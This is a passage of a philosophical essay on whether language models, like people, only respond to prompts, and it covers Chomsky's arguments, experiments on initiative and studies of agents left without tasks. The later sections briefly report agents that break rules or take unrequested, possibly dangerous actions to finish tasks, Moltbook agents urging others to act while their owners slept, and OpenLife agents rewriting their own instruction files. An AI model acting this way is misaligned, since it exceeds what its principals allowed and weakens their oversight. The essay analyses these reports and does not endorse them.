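Even the first premise is open to question. Carchidi allows that a programmer can make a model withhold its output, but says this only reinforces his point, because the programmer is then responsible for the silence. A model can also produce the end-of-reply token first, in which case the user sees nothing. If every such silence counts as the result of programming, no behaviour could count against the premise. One could equally say that a person always answers unless her upbringing or mood leads her not to.

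The third premise has a more serious problem. Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of the painting in Chomsky's example and asks for a comment. An observer who knows only that a prompt has arrived can predict that the model will produce some text, but not whether that text will call the painting Dutch, praise the light or mention that the frame is crooked. If the text includes "Dutch", the observer can point to the tiled floor, and if it includes "lonely", to the empty chair. The observer is then picking out the stimulus after reading the response, which is what Chomsky accused Skinner of doing.

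The same observer could also predict that a polite visitor will say something when her host asks what she thinks of the painting. Chomsky denied that anyone could predict what she would say. To compare the visitor and the model fairly, we have to ask the same question about both, but Carchidi compares the content of a person's remark with the fact that a model replies.

He could strengthen his case by bringing in the model's weights. An observer who knew the weights could calculate the probability of every reply in advance, which no one can do for the visitor. This would meet Chomsky's demand that the cause be identifiable before the effect.

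But this calculation is very different from stimulus control, because the prompt supplies only a small part of the information it uses. Skinner wanted to explain speech by the speaker's surroundings, but surroundings alone explain a model's replies no better than they explain a person's. Two models can comment differently on the same painting because their weights differ.

A language model is therefore a clear case that Chomsky's argument leaves out. Its surroundings do not explain the content of what it writes, but its words still have causes. Likewise, the failure of Skinner's theory does not show that people's words are uncaused.

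### Suitable remarks and useful ones

The contrast between people and models now depends mainly on the fourth and fifth premises, which distinguish functional appropriateness from the human kind. Chomsky's account of the human kind is quite modest. Carchidi quotes a passage in which Chomsky says that other people in the conversation recognise a remark as appropriate and might have reacted in similar ways themselves. Many chatbot replies meet that description.

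Carchidi adds that the listeners must not treat the speaker as an extension of themselves. This would exclude a chatbot if its users regard it as a tool. But it makes appropriateness depend on the listeners' attitude, so the same words could pass or fail depending on who reads them. For example, a reader who mistook a chatbot's letter for a person's would not be treating the writer as a tool, so the letter could pass.

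He also relies on the fact that people trained models to give suitable replies. Adults correct children too, and nobody thinks that a grown woman's remarks are merely functional because her parents taught her when to say "thank you". Carchidi reports a reply to this comparison from the linguist Mark Baker, who argues that children could not learn the creative aspect of language use from examples, because they would have to learn how not to be automata, and nobody can say what that lesson would contain. Baker concludes that the ability is probably innate.

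In the same 2007 work, Baker suggested that the ability is also beyond computers. Judging whether a remark is appropriate requires working out its most sensible interpretation, and he doubted that a computer could make such inferences. He thought this would explain why no program had reproduced the ability. Programs now produce suitable remarks on most subjects, so the lack of such a program can no longer be used as evidence, even if he is right that children are born with the ability.

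In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan rejects the idea that language has to be more than useful. In his view, people use language to do things, such as working out what others are thinking, coordinating plans and persuading people to act in their interests, and a system that does these things well has learnt to use language. He agrees that models were poor at conversation before developers trained them on instructions and suitable replies, and notes that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by its retrained version, ChatGPT. Carchidi thinks this later training is why a model's replies are only functional, whereas Lupyan sees it as part of how the model became a competent user of language.

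They disagree about people as much as about machines. If the point of speech is to get things done with others, functional appropriateness is the only kind of appropriateness. Lupyan can point to a woman who asks for the salt. Carchidi thinks speech is mainly a means of expressing thought, and that people can use it for any purpose or none, as when a woman remarks on the shape of a cloud to nobody in particular.

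Lupyan's piece is a commentary on *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published together with responses from many other researchers. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that language models are not a complete theory of language, but that linguists can learn a lot from them. They point out, for example, that models assign a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" than to "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". To do this, a model has to connect the verb with "keys" rather than with the nearer noun, "cabinet".

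This evidence weakens Carchidi's earlier doubts about unboundedness. In 2024, he had said that models differ from people in being able to learn artificial "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows. In their reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that every such language in that study was harder for the models to learn than English. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learnt an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Lupyan reports an informal test of a different skill, in which people and GPT-5 had to write grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". The participants rated both sets as about equally meaningless.

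Another of the commentaries claims that language models illuminate the mechanisms behind the creative aspect of language use, which linguists have long regarded as a mystery. A follower of Chomsky might answer that the mystery is how a speaker comes to use a particular sentence on a particular occasion, not how the brain can generate sentences. Linguists have studied the second question since the 1950s but set aside the first.

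That answer only partly succeeds, because a language model does more than generate grammatical sentences. Out of an enormous number of possible replies, it usually produces one that suits the conversation, by a process that engineers can run and examine. Descartes thought no mechanism could have this part of the ability. This does not show that human brains do it the same way. Resnik, another of the commentators, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

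Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would still learn a great deal from such aliens. They compare this to dolphins studying sharks, which find prey by electric fields rather than echoes. They think it is hard to maintain that today's best models don't understand language at all, and they describe models as the only systems besides the human brain that show "normal language use". Chomsky used a similar phrase for what he thought science might never explain. But Futrell and Mahowald use theirs for fluent, coherent conversation, which a model can produce without being free in Carchidi's sense.

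### Causes that nobody can identify

The philosopher Georges Rey supports much of Chomsky's linguistics but rejects this part of it. Carchidi quotes him as saying that human behaviour is "every bit as 'compelled'" as the motions of any machine. On this view, people seem free of control by stimuli only because so many causes act on them at once. The path of a leaf in the wind is also caused, even though nobody can predict it.

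One of Carchidi's replies is that Rey's side assumes what it needs to show, namely that speech has causes of this kind. This is partly fair. No one has traced an ordinary conversation back to its physical causes, so Rey's claim rests on a general view of nature and not on a successful explanation of speech. But the assumption that speech is uncaused is no better supported. Even if, as Carchidi says, nobody has offered a reason to think speech is determined, that would not show that it isn't.

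In the 2025 essay, Carchidi also argues that calling a state of the brain a "stimulus" takes away the word's psychological meaning. He is right, and Skinner could not have used the word that way without giving up his theory. But Resch can avoid the objection by speaking of causes instead, because his argument requires only that earlier states of the brain and its surroundings together produce what a person says.

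Carchidi's most interesting reply, made in the preprint, is that even a complete map of what happens in a speaker's body would not explain why her words are appropriate to the occasion. Since language is unlimited, she could have said anything, but she chose one of the few remarks that made sense. Potter and Mitchell try to solve this problem by including the meanings of brain states among the causes of behaviour. Carchidi objects that this describes the speaker's use of language without explaining it, and that it replaces causes with reasons.

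Language models cast doubt on this reply, because their computation can be mapped completely. An engineer can record every multiplication that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. That record does not by itself explain why "Austin" was a suitable answer, so Lindsey and colleagues had to look for larger patterns, such as the features for Texas. Every step that produced the answer still had a cause. So even if a physical map of the brain failed to explain why a remark was suitable, the remark could still have had physical causes.

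Mary Sue Campbell kept repeating questions during her amnesia, which suggests that people's remarks depend on identifiable causes more than we notice in ordinary conversation. One case can't settle the matter, but hers is easier to explain if memory is one of the hidden causes of what people say than if their remarks have no causes.

Chomsky says that circumstances incline people without compelling them. This is compatible with all the experiments on the wording of questions, since a wording that changes many people's answers still doesn't change everyone's. It would be equally compatible with a deterministic brain that was as hard to predict as Turing's small program at Manchester.

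Suppose a linguist in 1959 could have exchanged messages by teleprinter with a current language model, without knowing what it was. She describes Chomsky's painting and asks for comments. She cannot predict the comments, finds no limit to the sentences the model can form, and agrees that the comments suit the painting. If she applied the three conditions as Chomsky applied them to people, she would conclude that the comments were not controlled by stimuli, although the model's full specification determined every word. To detect the kind of difference Carchidi describes, she would have to stop typing and see whether the model ever sent a message first.

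## What people and models do when nobody prompts them

If the linguist at the teleprinter stopped typing, a language model by itself would never send her another message, while a person might soon ask whether she was still there. Tymes treated this kind of difference as essential to consciousness. It raises three separate questions: does anything happen inside a system that gets no input, does the system start its own activities, and does it set its own aims? A heart keeps beating without signals from the brain, but we wouldn't say it has aims. A sentry who may patrol whenever he likes decides when to start walking, but the army sets the purpose of his patrols.

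### Wandering minds and busy brains

In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to contact 2,250 adults at random moments. The app asked what they were doing, whether they were thinking about something else, and how they felt. In 47 per cent of the answers, people were thinking about something else.

In 2018, Paul Seli and colleagues objected that such figures depend heavily on how researchers ask. When they offered people a range of answers instead of yes or no, their estimates ran from about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on which answers they counted as mind-wandering. Killingsworth and Gilbert's claim that "a wandering mind is an unhappy mind" is also less certain than it was, since low mood can cause mind-wandering as well as result from it, according to *Low mood, worry and mind wandering in children*.

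A thought unrelated to a person's task may still have a prompt, as when a clerk stops filling in a form because he smells smoke. The comparison with language models therefore requires separating unprompted thoughts from those that are only off-task. *Mindfulness in the focus of the neurosciences* describes a study by Malia Mason and colleagues that does this. They interviewed people at rest immediately after a brain scan. The participants reported spending 26 per cent of the time thinking about things around them, 15 per cent on their physical state, and 59 per cent on thoughts unconnected with any present stimulus, mostly about the future or the past. Such reports can be wrong, because somebody who suddenly thinks of a holiday may not have noticed the song that reminded him of it.

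People with nothing to react to may also look for something. In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left participants alone in a room with only their thoughts. *Is thinking really aversive?*, which disputes Wilson's view that participants found thinking unpleasant, points out that their minds wandered a great deal, with an average rating of 6.94 on a scale from 1 to 9. In one version, the experimenters provided a button that gave an electric shock, but nobody asked participants to press it. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

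The brain is always active. It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. The neurologist Marcus Raichle estimated in *The Brain's Dark Energy* (2006) that dealing with the momentary demands of the environment may account for as little as 0.5 to 1 per cent of the brain's energy budget. Most of the rest supports activity that continues whether or not the person has a task. So the brain is active without input, but this activity can't all be thinking, because much of it continues in deep sleep and even under anaesthesia.

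A language model computes nothing between calls. A server may use the model's weights for other customers' requests in the meantime, but the weights stay the same. If a user comes back to a conversation after a week, the model continues from the same text as it would have after a second, unless the software adds the date.

Resch anticipated this objection and told Tymes that the brain only seems to run constantly, since a neuron may wait a millisecond or more between firings. But billions of other neurons are active while one waits, whereas no part of a model runs between calls. General anaesthesia would have supported Resch's case better. An anaesthetised patient isn't thinking about arithmetic, but she can multiply again when she wakes up, and nobody concludes from the gap that she never understood it. The gaps between calls therefore don't show what a model understands during a call.

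### Choosing when to move

The best-known experiments on starting an action without a cue come from the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In 1983, he and his colleagues asked a few students to flick a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot go round a clock face. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The students reported feeling the wish only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain had begun the action before the person decided on it.

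In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and cξ is random noise, where ξ is a new random number each time. Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The push and the leak balance when activity is at 0.2, and the noise typically moves it about 0.1 above or below that level. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves when a somewhat larger fluctuation than usual raises the activity to that level.

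This would explain the slow build-up. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, so they select stretches of noise that ended in a rise. The average climbs gradually even if nothing like a decision occurred at its start. Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people with unpredictable clicks and asking them to move as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, the electrical signal had already been drifting toward a readiness potential, although nobody could have prepared for the click.

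The constant push, I, comes from the instructions. The students moved their wrists because Libet had asked them to, and they decided only when. On Schurger's account, noise largely determined even the timing. Similarly, a language model can be told to write a row of dots and put in an X whenever it likes. If X has a probability of 2 per cent at each step, the first X will appear after about 50 tokens on average. The prompt doesn't fix when the X appears, but random timing hardly amounts to initiative.

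Neither Libet's students nor the model had any reason to prefer one moment to another, so these results may not apply to decisions people make for reasons. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential when people made arbitrary choices between charities, but little or none when their choice determined which charity would receive real money.

### Whether hunger and memories are prompts

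Tymes thought that even apathetic people show initiative, because if left alone they will still get up to eat. He granted that they do so in response to stimuli from their bodies, but a pure language model has no such stimuli. Whether the apathetic man who goes to the fridge has had a prompt depends on what the word covers:

| What counts as a prompt | A friend's question | Hunger | A memory |
|---|---|---|---|
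| Anything that causes a thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything that reaches the brain from outside it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anything that reaches the body from outside it | Yes | No | No |

In the broadest sense, only an uncaused thought would be unprompted. The parallel with humans then holds, but only as the physical version of the claim, which is equally true of rivers. In the narrowest sense, "unprompted" describes what people think and do when nothing around them calls for it. Much human thought is unprompted in this sense, if the reports that Mason's team collected are even roughly right. Resch therefore can't use the broad sense to defend his claim and then treat a hungry man as if he were answering a question.

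His opponents have to be consistent too. If a person's memories don't count as prompts because they are part of her, then an agent's stored notes don't count either if they are part of the agent. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its harness, which puts the notes and the timer inside the system. Both would be outside if the system were only the weights, but the weights alone are less like a whole person than like the parts of her brain that handle language, which also wait for signals from elsewhere. Tymes himself allowed that human minds might include a kind of language model.

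### What models write from almost nothing

A model needs some input to compute probabilities, so even an "empty" prompt usually contains a marker for the start of a text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) came close to an empty prompt by giving 16 openly available models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. They also left out the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

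The resulting 256,000 texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the most common ones varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27 per cent of their texts and mathematics in 25 per cent. Meta's Llama models tended towards literature, DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more often than the others, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. Some texts broke down into repetition, from 2 per cent of DeepSeek's to 10 per cent of Qwen's, and most of these ran to the length limit.

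The preferences must come mainly from the weights, since all the models received the same openings. They are a little like the subjects a person's thoughts return to, but they are a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, yet Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

When Kwon and Zou put the chat template back, the models often wrote a short question asking what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou attribute this to later training, which teaches models to work out what users intend. So some of the passivity critics notice in chatbots comes from how companies train them. The same training can narrow what models write about. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model with this training and the base version without it each answered eight vague requests 50 times, and the model with the training kept to far fewer topics.

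Two copies of a model can also prompt each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 200 conversations between two copies. Each lasted 30 turns and began with minimal instructions, such as telling the copies they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. In most, they went on to thank each other and discuss cosmic unity, with some Sanskrit and strings of emoji, and finally sent almost empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

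No person chose these subjects, so the conversations are a good example of content that the opening prompt doesn't explain. But each copy wrote only when it received the other's message. The pattern is also weak evidence that either copy had an aim, because two agreeable speakers who each build on the other's last remark may drift a long way in one direction without trying to.

### Agents without a task

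In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time in a loop. At the end of each cycle, the software called the model again with its earlier messages and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store memories and write to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, chose to study ant colonies. It invented a search method in which artificial ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four mistakes in its own code. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns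 to training rather than self-awareness. He also set the temperature low, between 0 and 0.2, so similar runs from the same prompt are not very surprising.

The agents had no task, but their prompt told them that they were "designed for continuous exploration", that all activity had to come from them, and that they must "proactively choose what to explore". An agent that invents a project after reading this is following an instruction, like a new employee whose manager tells her to use her initiative, though the agent itself still chose ants.

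Agents given less encouragement may do much less. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models, most of them small or fairly old, into folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables. The records contained problems that needed attention. In 1,800 runs, the researchers set no task and told the agents only "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", or to explore the environment and decide what to do. The agents read the records in 97 per cent of these runs, but in 80 per cent they wrote no file and carried on until the run reached its limit. In 32 per cent, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a short summary instead, 86 per cent of runs produced something.

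Kozachek and Srivastava made the folders static because in a real office, where files arrive and colleagues reply, nobody could tell an agent that sets its own direction from one that reacts to events. The same problem affects everyday judgements about people, whose surroundings are never static. The agents also had no way to ask a user anything, so some may have been inactive because they had a question they couldn't ask. The models ranged from Gemma 3, which never produced anything in the open-ended runs, to Apertus, which produced something in 90 per cent of them, but mostly empty boilerplate.

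In a longer experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory, social media accounts and a budget. A timer woke the agents at intervals they could later change themselves. At first they mostly replied to messages. In late April, the researchers deleted a standard instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and told the agents that they were artificial life. Afterwards, the share of messages sent with none from anyone else in the previous 15 minutes rose steeply.

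Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from this change in the prompt. The earlier quiet period is just as hard to interpret, because the prompt then included an instruction to have no goals. The agents produced a lot of work that nobody had assigned, including more than a thousand pieces of music. One sold a book of essays for $5, but none earned enough to cover its costs, so the researchers paid for their computing with an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that solves assigned problems well is much weaker at finding the problems that matter for its own survival.

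### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and became a public test of these questions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The agents discussed consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity.

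This could be read as initiative. According to Hindustan Times, the site's founder, Matt Schlicht, said that agents check it every 30 minutes or every couple of hours, as people check TikTok, and decide "on their own, without human input" whether to post. If so, nobody asked for any particular post, and the agents chose what to write about from what they found on the site. A person who opens an app out of habit and replies to a stranger has had little more prompting.

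On the other reading, the agents carried out standing orders. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a person had to set up each agent and wrote the files that specified its beliefs, personality and posting rules. In the experiment described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer prompted each agent every 20 minutes to follow the same seven steps in order, beginning with its notifications. Even when agents called for independence, they could still depend on permission. Hindustan Times reported in a second article that one agent complained that "most agents wait for a prompt" and urged others to work while their owners slept. Another agent answered that its human had just approved such a routine.

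People may also have written or ordered much of the content directly. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a security hole let anyone post as any agent. Li tried to separate autonomous posts from human-influenced ones by their timing, since an agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular ones. For each of 9,838 accounts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classed the 15 per cent of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55 per cent with a ratio above 1 as under human influence. None of the six most famous phenomena, such as the crustacean religion, started with a clearly autonomous account.

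This test is an odd guide to initiative because it finds agents that nobody interrupts but misses the ones that often decide to say nothing. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, the ratio for its gaps is √(1 − q). An agent that posts on half of its visits has a ratio of 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. To get below 0.5, it has to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Li's check on the method is also doubtful, because he reports in one place that accounts under human influence came back first after a 44-hour shutdown, and in another that the autonomous ones did.

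The first reading is right that an agent can write a post nobody requested, but the second explains why the agent visited the site and often what it was trying to achieve. Moltbook therefore gives some evidence that agents can start activities within a routine, but very little evidence that they set their own aims.

### A timer, a memory and sensors

Tymes suggested that a model left running and connected to a robot's sensors might escape his objection. Engineers can now build most of this. A timer, for example, removes the need for a person to start every call. In an overnight test of *GenericAgent* (2026), the software sent the agent an automatic message when its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then chose and carried out maintenance jobs within limits set by its developers. Unlike a chatbot, it started work without a person's request, but a program still prompted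 the model inside it.

Memory lets an agent continue a project from one call to the next. In OpenLife, agents could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act, so they wrote part of each new prompt themselves. Sensors supply the steady stream of input that Tymes found lacking, but a camera only gives a model more to react to. These additions remove much of the difference between people and whole agents in how they start activities, but the model itself still responds to a prompt, which now comes partly from memory and sensors.

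*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that systems designed to explore without a fixed task usually still have an engineered signal, such as novelty or prediction error, that defines progress. Similarly, people have hunger and curiosity because of evolution, not by choice. But they can also act against these drives, for example by fasting for a cause. An agent could replace the aim in its files with a new one, but to count this as setting its own aims, we would want to see it keep the new aim when its instructions conflicted with it.

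In 2026, several developers reported agents taking actions that nobody had requested. These actions may not show initiative, because no instruction specifies every step involved in carrying it out. If a woman asks a builder to stop a leak, he might tear out a wall without being asked to, but he does it to stop the leak. Similarly, when an agent breaks a rule to finish its task, the action is unrequested and may be dangerous, but the aim still came from the request. The case for initiative would be stronger if the agent did the same thing when doing so served no task.

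### People who wait for a prompt

A person who speaks only when spoken to may still understand everything. An extreme example is auto-activation deficit, a condition that Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois reviewed in 2001. It can follow damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing, and some report that their minds are empty during that time. They respond when somebody speaks to them or gives them a task, and their intelligence can be normal or nearly so.

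These patients lack much of what Tymes demanded, but when a doctor asks one of them to explain a proverb, he can give a sensible answer. It would be strange to say he didn't understand the proverb just because he would never have brought it up, so understanding doesn't require initiative. Initiative isn't enough for understanding either, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a timer starts cleaning every morning without understanding anything.

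These patients learnt what they know before their illness, when they still explored the world for themselves. Perhaps a mind needs initiative to acquire understanding, even if it can later do without it. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learnt to guide its movements by sight. The carried kitten failed tests such as putting out its paws as a surface approached, though it caught up after a few days of moving freely.

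During initial training, a language model is more like the kitten in the basket, because it doesn't choose the text it receives. This may be a good reason to doubt that it has learnt certain things, such as how objects respond to a push. But the kittens were tested on control of movement, and many people understand the French Revolution entirely from books a teacher chose for them.

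## Why each side finds the other's comparison unconvincing

Tymes and Resch agreed that brains only react to stimuli, but this brought them no closer on language models because they meant different things by "stimulus". Tymes was thinking of text that somebody sends, and Resch of anything that sets off activity in a brain. In Tymes's sense, models only react, while people often act without a stimulus. In Resch's sense, a person alone in a quiet room reacts all the time, but so does a model that works on a problem for an hour after one request, because each step responds to the one before. Both could be right, since the claims don't contradict each other.

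The two sides also tend to mean different things by "prompt". When a sceptic says that a model only answers prompts, she usually means that somebody has to type a request. When a defender replies that people also need prompts, he often means that every thought has some cause, such as a memory or hunger. The sceptic never denied that, so to her the reply only changes the meaning of the word.

Sceptics also change the meaning of "input". When invicta dismissed the self-prompting program AutoGPT because its objectives still served human demands, the word came to mean a background purpose rather than a message. By that standard, an engineer who spends a month alone designing a bridge is still responding to her client's phone call ordering it. A defender can reasonably complain that sceptics make the test harder whenever a machine passes it.

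### Different levels of description

In October 2025, a forum member named Showmee wrote that chatbots "merely predict the most probable next word", whereas a person truly understands what she is saying. This was the first reply in *How LLM-based chatbots work* (Pierre-Normand, 2025), a long discussion on a philosophy forum. Showmee's comparison describes the machine by the last step of its computation and the person by what she understands. Someone could reverse it by saying that a person merely moves her tongue and lips, whereas a model works out which state Dallas is in.

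The American blogger Scott Alexander calls this a confusion of levels in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He was answering readers who accepted that later training changes a model but insisted that it only adds layers to a next-token predictor. His comparison comes to roughly this:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learning method | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
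| How the system learns | By predicting what the senses will report next | By predicting the next token |
| What it can do as a result | Carry the one in a sum, or expect a tiger to pounce | Probably use a model of the world in a similar way |
| The machinery underneath | Doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of cells that track location | Spiral patterns in lists of numbers |

Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a student working out a sum isn't trying to reproduce, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander thinks that training a model to predict the next word likewise doesn't mean its thoughts must be about which word comes next.

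His best example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which really is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters are already in the line and compare that count with the expected line length. Using a separate feature for each count would take a hundred features for lines of a hundred characters. A single number that rises with the count would be more compact, but the model can't handle such numbers precisely enough. According to Alexander, the model instead places the counts along a spiral in six dimensions and compares them by, in effect, rotating the spiral. So "predicting the next token" describes the task, and a model may perform it by counting and comparing.

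This doesn't show that models understand anything, and Alexander allows that some differences between people and models might be important. One difference is how predictions are checked. He relies on predictive coding, an influential theory that the brain constantly compares its predictions with the sensory input that follows. A model makes a similar comparison during training. But when it answers a user, each token it picks becomes part of the text, and nothing from outside corrects it unless the harness supplies a result or the user objects. A sceptic could accept the whole table and still argue that this difference ties a person's thinking more closely to the world.

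Defenders also switch between levels of description. Pierre-Normand borrowed an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model has to predict the murderer's name at the moment a detective story reveals it. He argued that the model has to follow the plot and tell real clues from false ones to do this. Another member, Metaphysician Undercover, replied that it only has to know the author's habits. Pierre-Normand then asked about a chatbot that says who the murderer might be and explains how the clues fit together. Metaphysician Undercover answered, "You are changing the description now," on the grounds that the chatbot had first predicted a name, which is a word, and was now identifying a person.

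That is a fair criticism, but a human reader also produces a name, and her answer fits both descriptions too. It would be more useful to test whether the answer depends on the clues. Someone could rewrite an unpublished story so that the muddy boots belong to the cook instead of the butler, without changing the style. If the model then names the cook, the author's habits are a poor explanation for its answer.

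People probably mix the levels because they know such different things about the two systems. As a third member of the forum pointed out, engineers know in detail how a language model works, and nobody knows this about the human mind. Engineers mostly understand the arithmetic, and know far less about the methods that training has produced. Most descriptions of a model cover the arithmetic, while descriptions of people use ordinary words such as "believe" and "mean".

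### Why "determined" sounds worse when it describes a person

Many people seem to think that if earlier events determine what a person does, her mind plays no part in it. In their 2011 chapter *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, the philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and asked participants whether people's beliefs and desires there affect what they do. Participants tended to say no. Nahmias and Murray call this inference "bypassing" because it assumes that the causes go around a person's mind instead of through it.

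An example from Knobe's *Free Will and the Scientific Vision* (2014) shows that the inference is invalid. Suppose a house has burnt down, and a neighbour learns that an event three days ago completely caused its destruction. She will assume that the event was the fire, rather than conclude that the fire had no effect on the house.

People don't make this mistake about machines. When Knobe asked participants about computers in the same universe, they tended to say that the programs and data affect what the computers do. Other participants tended to say that emotions affect facial expressions in that universe. Knobe's explanation is that most people picture a human decision, but not a computer's operation, as the act of a monarch who listens to advisers and then freely chooses. In this picture, beliefs and desires are only the advisers, so if something causes the decision, the monarch has not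 made it.

If he is right, someone can follow every step of the human parallel and still find it absurd. When she hears that her thoughts are determined, she takes this to mean that her reasons make no difference to them. She knows that they do, so she rejects the parallel. A computer's output being determined seems normal to her, because she expects computers to work that way. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments asked about language models or understanding, but it would explain why the word "determined" can seem harmless to a defender and plainly false to a sceptic.

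The effect is weaker for reasoning than for decisions. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013), gave one group a story in which John decides to have French fries, another a story in which he adds 39 and 6, and a third a story in which an earthquake knocks down a tree. In each story, earlier events completely cause the outcome. Participants rated bypassing statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement:

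| Story | Average agreement that the usual cause has no effect | Share who denied that such events happen there at all |
|---|---|---|
| A decision about lunch | 4.75 | 47% |
| A sum | 3.50 | 12% |
| A falling tree | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of those who read about lunch said that nobody in such a universe makes decisions, but few of those who read about the sum said that nobody there adds. The comparison is rough, because the statement about decisions mentioned what people think and want, while the one about sums mentioned only the numbers they add. Also, 63 of the 158 participants failed a question about the story, which left 95 for the analysis. Still, the result suggests that a defender will do better with an example like multiplication than with one about choosing what to say.

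Researchers disagree about why people give these answers. Nahmias and Murray think that people deny free will in the determined universe because they make the bypassing mistake. Rose and Nichols argue that people first conclude that nobody there is free, then agree with the bypassing statements to express this. Their own data, from 60 participants, fitted only this order, whereas the data Murray and Nahmias had collected fitted either. Many bypassing answers also persisted when Murray and Nahmias added a statement that bypassing did not occur, falling only from 66 to 49 per cent.

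Knobe (2025) reports in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that many later studies have repeated the basic result, though it is less clear what it means. Sam Murray, another philosopher, replied that some participants in his own research contradicted themselves by agreeing that a man would do something no matter what, and also that he had a slight chance of choosing otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Murray suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

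*Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing* (Björnsson and Pereboom, 2014) distinguishes two ways of denying free will. Some people claim that the relevant kind of willing has no effects. Others accept that it has effects but deny that it gives anyone enough control to count as free. Only the first kind of claim, applied to understanding, would help the argument from determination, because it would mean that understanding contributes nothing to the answer. Determinism doesn't imply that. At most, it could show that a person who understands a question is not free in how she answers it.

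### Copies, resets and reruns

Anyone who has a model's files can copy it, return it to an earlier state and run it again, and with the right software the rerun will be exact. Nobody can do any of this to a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has drawn attention to this difference, which the comparison with humans leaves out. He has also speculated that nobody could ever do it to a person, because some of the brain's fine detail may consist of unknown quantum states, which quantum mechanics makes impossible to copy perfectly. Nobody knows whether that detail matters to thought.

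In the experiments on free will, philosophers have used a story about a universe that restarts again and again from the same conditions, so that everyone in it makes the same decisions every time. A girl who learns to multiply on the first run will learn it on every run. It is hard to see why rerunning her life would take away the understanding she had the first time, and an exact copy of her would be able to multiply too.

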